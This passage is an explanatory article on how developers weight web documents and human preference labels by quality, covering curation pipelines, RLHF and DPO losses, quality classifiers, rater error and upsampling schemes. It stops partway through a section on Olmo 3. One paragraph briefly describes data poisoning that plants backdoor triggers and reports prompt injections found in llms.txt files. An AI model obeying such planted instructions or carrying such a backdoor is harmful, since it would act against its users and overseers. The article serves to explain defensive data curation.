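# Weighting web data and human feedback by quality in model training

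## Web text, human ratings and what a training weight does

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers usually build one in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers later adjust the model using people's judgments of its answers, so that it follows instructions and gives replies that people want. The data varies in quality at both stages. A web crawl collects spam and garbled menus along with encyclopedia articles, and the people who judge answers differ in skill, care and taste. Developers therefore let some documents and judgments count more than others. A training weight is the number that sets how much each one counts.

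### From the crawl to the training text

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages collected in two weeks from 40.2 million hosts, including 0.7 billion pages at addresses new to the archive. To study which pages are worth keeping, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, pooled everything the archive held from before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens.

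Developers rarely train on raw web pages. They first turn the crawled pages into training text with a curation pipeline, a sequence of extraction, deduplication, filtering and scoring steps. In the *DataComp-LM* pipeline, software first extracts the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules then discard pages that are not in English, are too short or repeat themselves. Another step removes near-duplicates. Finally, a small classifier gives each remaining document a quality score, and the pipeline keeps only the documents that score high enough. Replacing the archive's own pre-extracted text with a better extraction raised the average score on a core set of benchmark tasks from 20.7 to 24.1.

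Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran the same steps on a random sample of 670 million tokens. The English filter alone left 28.2 percent of the text, and the full set of rules left 13 percent. The whole pipeline left 2.1 percent, which amounts to giving roughly 98 percent of the sample a weight of zero before training starts.

### Learning from comparisons

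A pretrained model continues a text, which is different from answering a question well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI partly closed that gap with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI used a test to screen about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into preference comparisons, in which a rater chooses between two responses to one prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. "Rater" here means anyone who judges model outputs, whether a paid annotator, an expert, a user or a voter.

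Training needs numbers, and the usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

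When two responses have equal rewards, raters choose each one half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, raters choose the one with the higher reward about 73 percent of the time, and when they differ by 2, about 88 percent.

A reward model is a network that estimates this hidden score. Developers train it on the comparisons by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. The reward model's scores then guide a round of reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses and shifts towards those that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT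 with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparisons used to train InstructGPT covered only about 33,000 prompts, a tiny dataset next to a web corpus, so each rater had a good deal of influence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised reinforcement-learning problem has a known best solution, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap, and what remains is a loss on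 the language model itself:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$. A comparison has the most influence on the model when the model currently orders the two responses opposite to the label. This is sensible if the label is right, but the loss treats mislabelled comparisons the same way, so wrong labels can have more influence than correct ones. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes the objective as the foundation of modern preference-alignment methods, while *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that it matches RLHF only under an implicit assumption.

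### Three ways to set a weight

Pretraining, reward modelling and DPO all minimise a sum of losses, one per example. For a document, the loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to its tokens. For a comparison, it is one of the two preference losses above. Calling the loss on example $i$ $\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, weighted training minimises

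$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

Ordinary training sets every $w_i$ to 1. Dropping a document sets its weight to 0, which is why the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls data selection a hard version of reweighting. Including a document three times sets its weight to 3, since its term occurs three times in the sum. Multiplying a document's loss by a constant can give it any weight, including a fraction.

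When OpenAI researchers trained a reward model for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), filtering out doubtful labels generally made the model less accurate. Low-confidence labels helped less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than omitting them, which is an argument for giving them a weight between 0 and 1.

In theory, dropping documents, repeating them and multiplying their loss are the same operation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that repeating data and multiplying its loss are equivalent under full gradient descent, where every update uses the entire dataset. The two methods differ in real training, where each update uses a small random batch. Suppose that one document in a hundred deserves ten times the usual weight and that a batch holds 100 documents. If the developer multiplies the loss, about 37 percent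 of batches contain no such document, and the rest contain one or more, each with ten times the usual influence on the update. If the developer repeats the documents instead, nearly every batch contains several, each with the usual influence. The average influence is the same, but the updates vary more when the loss is multiplied. In a translation experiment with plentiful Czech and scarce Romanian data, the researchers measured a variance of 2.25 in the size of the batch gradients with loss weighting and 0.62 with repetition. Repetition learned the scarce language faster but was more prone to overfitting, in which the model fits the repeated examples at the expense of new ones.

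Repeated data also loses value as the number of passes grows. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reported that a model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) put the value of a second pass at 0.87 to 1.02 times that of fresh data. By eight passes, the value had fallen to zero or below for models trained on 5 tokens per parameter, and to about 0.65 for those trained on 300. A document that a model has seen eight times has a nominal weight of 8, but its effect can be much smaller.

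Multiplying the loss on some of the training data doesn't change how often the model sees that data, which can be an advantage. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general-knowledge text to one part mathematics. Doubling the loss on the mathematics, with the data unchanged, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 27.67 to 38.59 percent, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from 31.40 to 32.27 percent. Larger multipliers kept improving the maths but eventually reduced general knowledge. A change in the data mixture alters both how much of a domain the model sees and how strongly errors in that domain drive learning, whereas this experiment changed only the second. These are small models, and the right multiplier may well differ elsewhere.

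A dropped document takes no computation, whereas one with a weight of 0.1 takes as much as it would at full weight. But *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* objects that hard filtering and resampling change the size of the dataset and often reduce its diversity, and argues for adjusting loss weights during training instead. Dropping is also hard to undo, because later training can't reveal that a dropped page was scored wrongly.

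### Tired raters, biased raters and planted pages

A training weight is only as reliable as the quality judgment it is based on, and examples can be flawed in different ways. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the standard distinction between random error, which scatters labels in no consistent direction, and systematic error, which shifts them in a consistent direction. Deliberate corruption needs its own category because someone chooses which errors to introduce.

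Tired raters can be expected to make random errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater in a public preference dataset who gave the same reply, which merely repeated the prompt, a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. Errors like this weaken the signal without reversing it. If careful raters would prefer response A 90 percent of the time and a fifth of the labels flip at random, the figure falls to 74 percent and the Bradley-Terry gap falls from about 2.2 to 1.0. A still comes out ahead, and more labels will make that clearer. Asking several people also helps. In the summarization project, taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

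Fatigue may bias a rater's labels as well as add random errors. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students also produced longer and longer runs of the same label. Such runs lean in one direction, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's changing state systematically distorts preference labels.

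A textbook example of systematic error is a rater who always prefers the longer answer. This rater is consistent, so a reward model can fit the choices perfectly by adding a bonus for length. Collecting more labels from the same person only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators tend to pick longer responses, that reward models learn length as a proxy for quality, and that RLHF can turn a slight skew in the data into a large one. The skew can be very slight. In the preference data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

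Mohri and colleagues distinguish irrelevant text, which mostly did not harm large models in their experiments, from text that is wrong about what a model should learn. They expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it is trained on enough pages with that error. In a brief search of Common Crawl for documents relevant to exam questions, they found few such contradictions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.14 refuted it.

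Averages of that kind give little assurance against pages planted on purpose. Poisoned data is data that someone places in a training set to change what the model does, for instance to install a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can earn a high quality score by writing the page to look like good text. People already plant text for machines to read. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files (notes that site owners write for language models) from its July 2026 crawl and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model that reads the page. These injections target models in use rather than in training, but the crawler still collected them.

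### Why a clean sample is hard to get

All of this would be easier with a trusted reference set, a subset of the data known to be clean or correctly labelled. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, assumed that a small part of the training data was clean and used it to correct for errors in the rest, including severe ones. *DataFlex* (2026) describes another approach, which lowers a training example's weight if learning from it would not also improve performance on a held-out set. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) described a small trusted set as cheap to acquire and highly valuable. That is reasonable for image labels, since a person can see whether a photograph shows a cat.

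Web text is too plentiful for people to check in full. A person who spent one minute on each of the 200 billion documents in the *DataComp-LM* pool would need about 380,000 years. Checking a sample can give a decent estimate of common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If one page in a million is poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 pages has about a 99% chance of containing no poisoned pages. It is also unclear what the checkers should look for, since *DataComp-LM* found human quality judgments to be of limited value in picking out good training text. *SAP* (2024) notes that expert checking may be impractical for large datasets and instead treats the examples that the trained model fits best as trustworthy. This takes little effort but is somewhat circular, because the model has learned from the suspect data too.

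On questions of taste, spending more money doesn't settle whose labels belong in the trusted set, because people disagree. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. In the summarization project, even the researchers agreed on only about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, and on about 95 percent of those they had discussed together. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers. A reference set written by experts would likewise record the experts' taste. A rater's reliability, the estimated probability that the rater's label matches the answer being sought, is also harder to define when people may be seeking different answers.

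In practice, developers mostly compute their scores from the suspect data or from a stand-in for clean data. Any such score raises the questions of what it measures, how much using it to set training weights improves a model, and which bad inputs it misses.

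## What a document quality score measures

A document quality score measures a proxy for quality, because nobody can measure a page's quality directly. Developers pick a property that software can compute for billions of pages, such as the share of characters that are letters or the page's similarity to a set of good examples, and hope that it correlates with how useful the text is for training.

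### Rules about the form of a page

The simplest scores come from hand-written rules based only on the text's form. One common rule drops pages of 50 words or fewer. Another drops pages whose ratio of alphabetic characters is below 0.8, which catches garbled text. Such rules take little compute, and anyone can see why a page failed. But their thresholds are suited to general web text, so they can drop a page of algebra because it has few letters. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) lowered the letter threshold to 0.26, halved the word threshold and removed five rules. They also exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules. This kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, whereas the standard rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

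The loss is heaviest in technical text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight language model, applied the standard rules to the web pages on science, code and mathematics chosen for the final training mixture. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each group.

Reflection therefore searched for its own rules. A language model graded a sample of thousands of pages in each subject area from 0 to 4. For every candidate rule $F$, the company then computed how much the average grade rose for the text lost:

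$$e(F) = \frac{\bar q_{\text{keep}} - \bar q_{\text{all}}}{r(F)}$$

Here $\bar q_{\text{keep}}$ is the average grade of the text the rule keeps, $\bar q_{\text{all}}$ is the average before the rule applies, and $r(F)$ is the fraction of tokens the rule removes. A rule that removes a tenth of the text and lifts the average from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Reflection's staff looked at the pages the leading rules would remove, picked a rule, applied it and searched again. So even a rule that only counts characters can depend on a language model's grades, and therefore on the grading prompt.

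### Classifiers trained on good examples

Rules of this kind can't separate a clear explanation from an advertisement of the same length, so developers train classifiers to do it. One of the best-known open examples comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM). Li and colleagues gathered about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative, and trained a fastText model to tell them apart. FastText is a small, fast program that computes a probability from what it has learned about each word and pair of neighbouring words in a document.

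A web page's quality score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the page belongs with its positive training examples. Those examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had already passed the simple filtering rules. The pipeline keeps the top-scoring 10 percent of pages.

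Li and colleagues also tried other sets of positive examples, keeping the 10 percent cut-off and training a 7-billion-parameter model each time. Guessing gives 0 on the core score, where a perfect result is 100, and about 25 on MMLU.

| Positive examples | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0 |
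| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Using forum posts and machine-written answers as positives gave a core score more than 5 points higher than using Wikipedia. A developer who went by reputation would probably have chosen Wikipedia, because its editors check its articles. The positives serve as the trusted reference set here, although nobody had verified them. They were chosen because models trained on the resulting pages did well on benchmarks, so what counts as quality depends partly on those benchmarks.

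Although the classifier is simple, it outperformed a language model in a comparison using smaller models. Filtering with fastText gave a core score of 30.2, compared with 28.6 for asking a language model whether each page was helpful and 27.5 for no quality filter.

### Classifiers that reproduce a language model's grades

The other widely used open classifier was built for FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Its developers prompted a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to grade sample pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. Running that model on an entire crawl would cost too much, so they trained a 110-million-parameter network to predict the grades. The usual cut-off is a score of 3.

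Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the scoring prompt. None of its five criteria mentions accuracy. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas relevant to a school curriculum. The fourth goes to pages that resemble a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises and solutions. Their ideas must also not be too advanced for grade-school pupils, so an excellent introduction to topology should not earn the fourth point.

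A developer can change what counts as quality by changing the prompt. For *GAPERON*, an open project to build French and English language models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. Their prompt listed accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They too trained a small classifier on the labels, and most of its mistakes were between neighbouring grades. The prompt reflects what its author wanted, as the positive examples do in DCLM, and the small classifier adds its own errors.

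### Several scores in one number

A single score can hide a serious fault in an otherwise good page, so some developers give each page several scores and then decide how much each one counts. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) set these weights by hand for *RefinedGAW*, a collection of 122 million documents from German academic websites. A language model labelled each document on 18 properties, and the ranking uses seven of them. Content quality, educational value, signs of reasoning and freedom from marketing count double, while information density, completeness and the share of real content on the page count once. The total runs from 0 to 132, so each double-weighted property contributes up to 24 points and each of the others up to 12. Idahl and colleagues call this a convenience ranking and acknowledge that they checked it against neither human judgments nor training results.

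A document's quality score depends on the formula that combines its individual scores as well as on their weights. *CuraWeb* gives each document nine scores. It combines the scores for writing quality with a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. A page with scores of 5, 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1. *CuraWeb* adds the scores for the value of the content, so that real expertise can make up for a weakness elsewhere.

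Su, Kong and colleagues combined three classifiers to score documents for *Nemotron-CC* (2025), a corpus from the chip company Nvidia. Two reproduce the educational grades given by different language models, and the third is DCLM's. Each classifier sorts the documents into 20 ranks, and a document receives the highest of its three ranks. This finds good pages that a single classifier would miss, but it also gives a bad page a high rank if even one classifier overrates it.

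*Meta-rater* (2025), by Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, learns how to weight quality scores instead of setting the weights by hand. The researchers trained many small models on data selected with different weightings, fitted a regression to predict a model's loss from the weighting, and chose the weighting with the lowest predicted loss. This gives evidence for the weights, but that evidence depends on the text used to measure the loss, which someone still has to choose.

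### Scores for whole sites

All of these scores come from the words on a page. Search engines have long used another kind of evidence, the links between pages. PageRank, the best-known link-based method, scores a page by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. It has done poorly as a filter for training data. When Li and colleagues kept the top 20 percent of pages by PageRank, the core score fell from 27.5 to 26.1.

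Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, got better results from other measures of a site's position. They took Common Crawl's map of links between 13.9 million hosts, a host being roughly a website, and computed each host's betweenness centrality:

$$B(h) = \sum_{a,\,b} \frac{n_{ab}(h)}{n_{ab}}$$

The sum runs over every pair of other hosts $a$ and $b$, where $n_{ab}$ is the number of shortest paths of links from $a$ to $b$, and $n_{ab}(h)$ is the number of those that pass through the host $h$. A host scores high if it lies on many shortest paths between other parts of the web. Each page gets the score of its host. The calculation took less than six hours on four graphics processors.

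Facebook, Google and YouTube have the highest centrality, so centrality is a poor measure of good writing. Training on only the most central sites did not work best either. Badoni and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and averaged their results over 23 tasks. Models trained on randomly chosen pages scored 39.8 percent, and those trained on an equal mixture of pages from the most central and most peripheral sites scored 41.4 percent. Selecting pages by DCLM's quality score alone raised the average to 42.3 percent, and combining that score with centrality raised it to 43.8 percent.

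That last figure is the best of 18 combinations, but all 18 beat the quality score alone by at least half a point. Position in the web therefore seems to carry information that the words don't. With models of about 400 million parameters, the mixture beat random pages by only 0.1 points. A site score also rates a careful essay and a string of abuse equally if they appear on the same social network.

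### A company's test of three classifiers

There are many ways to build a quality score, and one way to compare the resulting classifiers is to test them on pages whose quality is clear. Reflection did this for the English web pages used to train Beam. Its staff picked a small set of pages, labelled each as good or bad, and chose cases meant to expose particular failures, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good page higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

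Reflection also prompted a language model to judge document quality, and trained its own classifier on several hundred thousand of the judge's labels. It also tested classifiers against the judge's labels on ordinary web pages. In another test, a judge model compared about 100 pages in pairs to produce a ranking, and Reflection computed how closely each classifier's ranking matched it.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | fastText on Reflection's labels | Reflection's classifier |
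|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ordinary web pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (rank correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

Every row measures classifiers against Reflection's standard. Reflection's classifier was trained on the judge's labels, so it agreed with more of them on ordinary pages than classifiers built for other purposes did. The hand-picked pages are a more independent test, because staff labelled them directly. The judge agreed well with those labels, with a kappa of 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the set was small and deliberately adversarial, so FineWeb-Edu's 0.517 doesn't mean that its score is no better than chance on the web as a whole. FineWeb-Edu's developers also wanted pages suitable for schools, which excludes even a good essay if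 its subject is taboo.

The fastText column helps separate the labels' effect from the model's. On ordinary pages, Reflection's labels raised a fastText classifier's score from DCLM's 0.595 to 0.850, and a more capable model added another 0.1. On the hand-picked hard cases, the labels added about 0.1 and the model about 0.17. The model's larger contribution there fits the purpose of the hard cases, since a count of words and word pairs will often miss what is good about an essay on an unpleasant subject.

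A classifier that agrees with a judge's ratings may not select the most useful training data, as Reflection acknowledged. DCLM's classifier ranks pages almost independently of Reflection's judge, yet the pages it favors train good models. Reflection therefore trained models on pages scored by each classifier, using the same schedule to repeat high-scoring pages more often. It measured compute efficiency, which is the compute a baseline would need to reach the same loss divided by the compute actually used. Reflection's classifier averaged 1.35 on general web text, with DCLM's as the baseline. This is stronger evidence than any AUC, though the loss was measured on validation text that Reflection had assembled.

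### What a classifier filter keeps

In tests reported in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that the usual explanation for the success of a filter like DCLM's is inadequate. That explanation holds that text resembling good examples is good.

Researchers filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets, including OpenOrca (machine-written answers to instructions), KnowledgePile (web text chosen for its knowledge content), a collection of mathematical pages, and the questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test. For each reference set, they converted documents into lists of 384 numbers representing their content, fitted a simple classifier to separate the reference set from the web, and kept the highest-scoring fraction of web pages. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on these pages, always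 keeping enough text to avoid training on any of it twice, and measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the reference set.

If the filter found text like the reference set, stricter filtering should have raised accuracy and lowered the loss on that set. Accuracy generally rose as the filter tightened, but with the mathematical pages it fell again at the strictest cuts. For every reference set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

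The reason is in what a classifier estimates. If $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of a document in the reference set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ its probability on the web, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

The score depends only on the ratio of a document's probability in the reference set to its probability on the web. Suppose that plain explanatory prose makes up 30 percent of the reference set and 15 percent of the web, while solved exercises make up 5 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the web. The prose has a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67. The exercises have a ratio of 50 and a score of 0.98. A strict filter keeps the exercises and drops the prose, although the reference set contains six times as much prose. A model trained on the filtered data will predict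 nearly a third of the reference set poorly.

Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score. As the filter tightened, models became steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which most resembles ordinary web pages. Further training on the top tenth also raised a larger model's accuracy on the ARC-Easy science test, while the same amount of training on the whole set did not.

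A method designed to reproduce the mix of text in the reference set showed the opposite pattern. With OpenOrca as the reference, it led to a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier filter did, but worse benchmark results.

They then asked whether filtered pages could beat the reference set itself if there were enough of it to train on. OpenOrca is too small for this comparison, so they built a large substitute from the 20 percent of web pages that scored highest against it. They trained a new classifier with the substitute as its positive examples, then trained a model on the top 1 percent of pages in the classifier's ranking. That model reached 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for one trained directly on the substitute. Because the substitute was also filtered web text, the experiment compares a tight filter with a loose one. Whether filtered pages would beat a large library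 of carefully edited text remains open.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that a small collection of good text is more useful for building a filter than for training a model. Their experiments are strong evidence that the filter doesn't reproduce the reference set, but weaker evidence that everything it removes is bad, because the classifier gives lower scores to text that is more common on the web than in the reference set.

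For example, OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca documents used in training didn't remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers used shorter web pages as negative examples.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the scores put text in a sensible order. They proposed that dataset A is cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A has a lower loss than a model trained on B, even when both are tested on B. When they corrupted documents by shuffling their tokens, models trained on data with fewer shuffled documents mostly did better even on data with more. Classifier scores did not produce this kind of order. A model trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5 percent of pages better than a model trained on that top 5 percent, possibly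 because the middling pages were more varied.

### Style and usefulness for benchmarks

A quality score can track at least four things: a page's style, its usefulness for benchmarks, how informative it is, and whether it is true. These are often correlated on ordinary pages, so finding out which ones a score tracks requires unusual pages where they differ.

To isolate the effect of style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10 percent of the original length. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages for two classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. At the cut-off of 3, rewriting got about 6 percent of the pages past FineWeb-Edu's filter, and 5 and 7 percent past the other two. The effect appeared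 in all 26 subject areas they examined. One page, a customer review of a chocolate and rose tea, went from 0.52 to 2.76.

Some of this rise comes from the grading prompt, which rewards coherence and a consistent style, and tidier text may be slightly better to learn from. But rewriting a tea review did not make it two points more educational. Part of the error comes from the original grader. Students who graded 100 pages with the same prompt gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than Llama 3.1 did. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most when rewritten, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

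A quality score can also favor text that is useful for benchmarks, including the benchmark questions themselves. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their solutions, among 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5 percent. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked the questions high, but their own classifier did not. Keeping only the top 5 percent of pages by DCLM's score would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training text. The likely cause is that DCLM's classifier learned from OpenHermes and ELI5 as examples of good text, and both consist largely of questions followed by short explanations.

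DCLM's filter may let test answers into the training data, but such leaks don't explain DCLM's own result on MMLU. Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they could detect from DCLM's corpus and trained a new model, which scored 52.7 percent on MMLU, compared with 51.8 before. Leaked questions may still inflate scores elsewhere. Godey and colleagues found 24 percent of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers used DCLM's filter, and 1 percent in that of its predecessor. The count includes false alarms, because some questions are as generic as "Which of the following statements is true?" A milder explanation for the filter's good results is that it favours text written like an exam, and that practice with this format helps.

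Godey and colleagues' models show that better writing doesn't always come with better benchmark results. In an early test, small models trained on the top tenth of pages by the researchers' quality score did about as well as those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The full-sized models then scored lower on benchmarks than comparable models, although a language model acting as judge tended to rate their writing higher. The researchers list other possible causes, including details of the training code, so the filter may not fully explain the lower scores.

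### Information and truth

A page is informative if a reader can learn something from it, and some pages on educational subjects aren't informative. One of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's examples begins with an invitation to teachers to show their students how to encrypt binary messages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it a score of 4.17, well above the cut-off. The page uses the vocabulary of a lesson, but it consists of a description of a worksheet and picture credits, and it explains nothing about binary code.

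The scores in *CuraWeb* give a rough measure of how much writing quality differs from content quality. Across its documents, the writing score had a correlation of 0.69 with coherence, 0.52 with knowledge and 0.01 with practical helpfulness. These scores are one language model's ratings, passed through a smaller model, and they don't measure what a person would learn from each page. Still, filtering on writing alone would apparently do almost nothing to raise the practical helpfulness of the selected documents.

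Truth is the hardest of the four to judge from a page's text. If the year of discovery in an accurate 500-word article on penicillin were changed from 1928 to 1938, the score from DCLM's classifier should hardly change. The classifier uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and the edit affects only three of the article's 999. Nothing about "1938" itself marks it as wrong. This example reverses the rewriting experiment by keeping the style fixed and changing the facts.

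Including accuracy in a grading prompt helps only in part. With Godey and colleagues' prompt, Llama 3.1 might well detect a wrong date for penicillin, because the right one is common in its training data. It has less data on an obscure village or a new drug, and the prompt's mention of credible sources may simply raise the scores of pages that cite some. The classifier that scores the whole corpus is far smaller than Llama and processes at most the first 512 tokens of each document, so it cannot detect errors that come later.

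DCLM's filter doesn't check facts, but this may do little harm for most of the web. People who write carefully probably take some care over their facts too, so selecting well-written pages can also select more accurate ones. This gives no protection against someone who poisons the data with polished but false pages.

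## From quality scores to sampling weights

A quality score ranks documents, but a developer still has to decide how often the model trains on each one. Developers usually group documents with similar scores into quality tiers and give each tier a repeat rate, the average number of times the model trains on a document in that tier. At a rate of 1.6, the model trains on every document in the tier once and on a random 60 percent of them a second time. At 0.4, it trains once on a random 40 percent and not at all on the rest. The repeat rate is a training weight applied through sampling instead of through the loss.

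### Three rules for one budget

The simplest rule is a cut-off, which gives every document above some score the same weight and drops the rest. If a strict cut-off leaves less text than the training run needs, the developer can repeat all the remaining text equally, which is called uniform repetition. A more gradual rule repeats better text more often, so that the best text appears more than once in training and mediocre text appears once or not at all.

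To compare the rules, suppose a web corpus has five tiers of 1 trillion tokens each, graded from 5 for the best to 1 for the worst, and the developer has a training budget of 4 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Repeat rates, best tier first | Different tokens seen | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off below the fourth tier | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4.0 trillion | 3.5 |
| Top two tiers repeated | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 trillion | 4.5 |
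| Falling repeat rate | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 3.2 trillion | 4.0 |

All three rules use the same amount of compute. Repeating the top two tiers gives the highest average grade but only half as much distinct text as the cut-off, and the falling rate lies between them on both measures. Which rule trains the best model depends on how much worse the lower tiers are and how quickly repeated text loses its value. In principle, the developer should repeat a good tier until another pass over it would help no more than a first pass over the next tier down.

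The falling rate also limits the damage from a wrong score. If the classifier puts a useful page in the third tier by mistake, the model still has an 80 percent chance of training on it, whereas repeating only the top two tiers would exclude the page.

### Olmo 3's upsampling curves

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe quality-aware upsampling, in which the sampling rate falls as quality falls. They used it to train Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They first removed as much repetition from the web text as they could, and deleting copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Pages that exist in many copies tend to be slightly better than average, so this step discarded some information about quality, but it let the team choose which pages to repeat.

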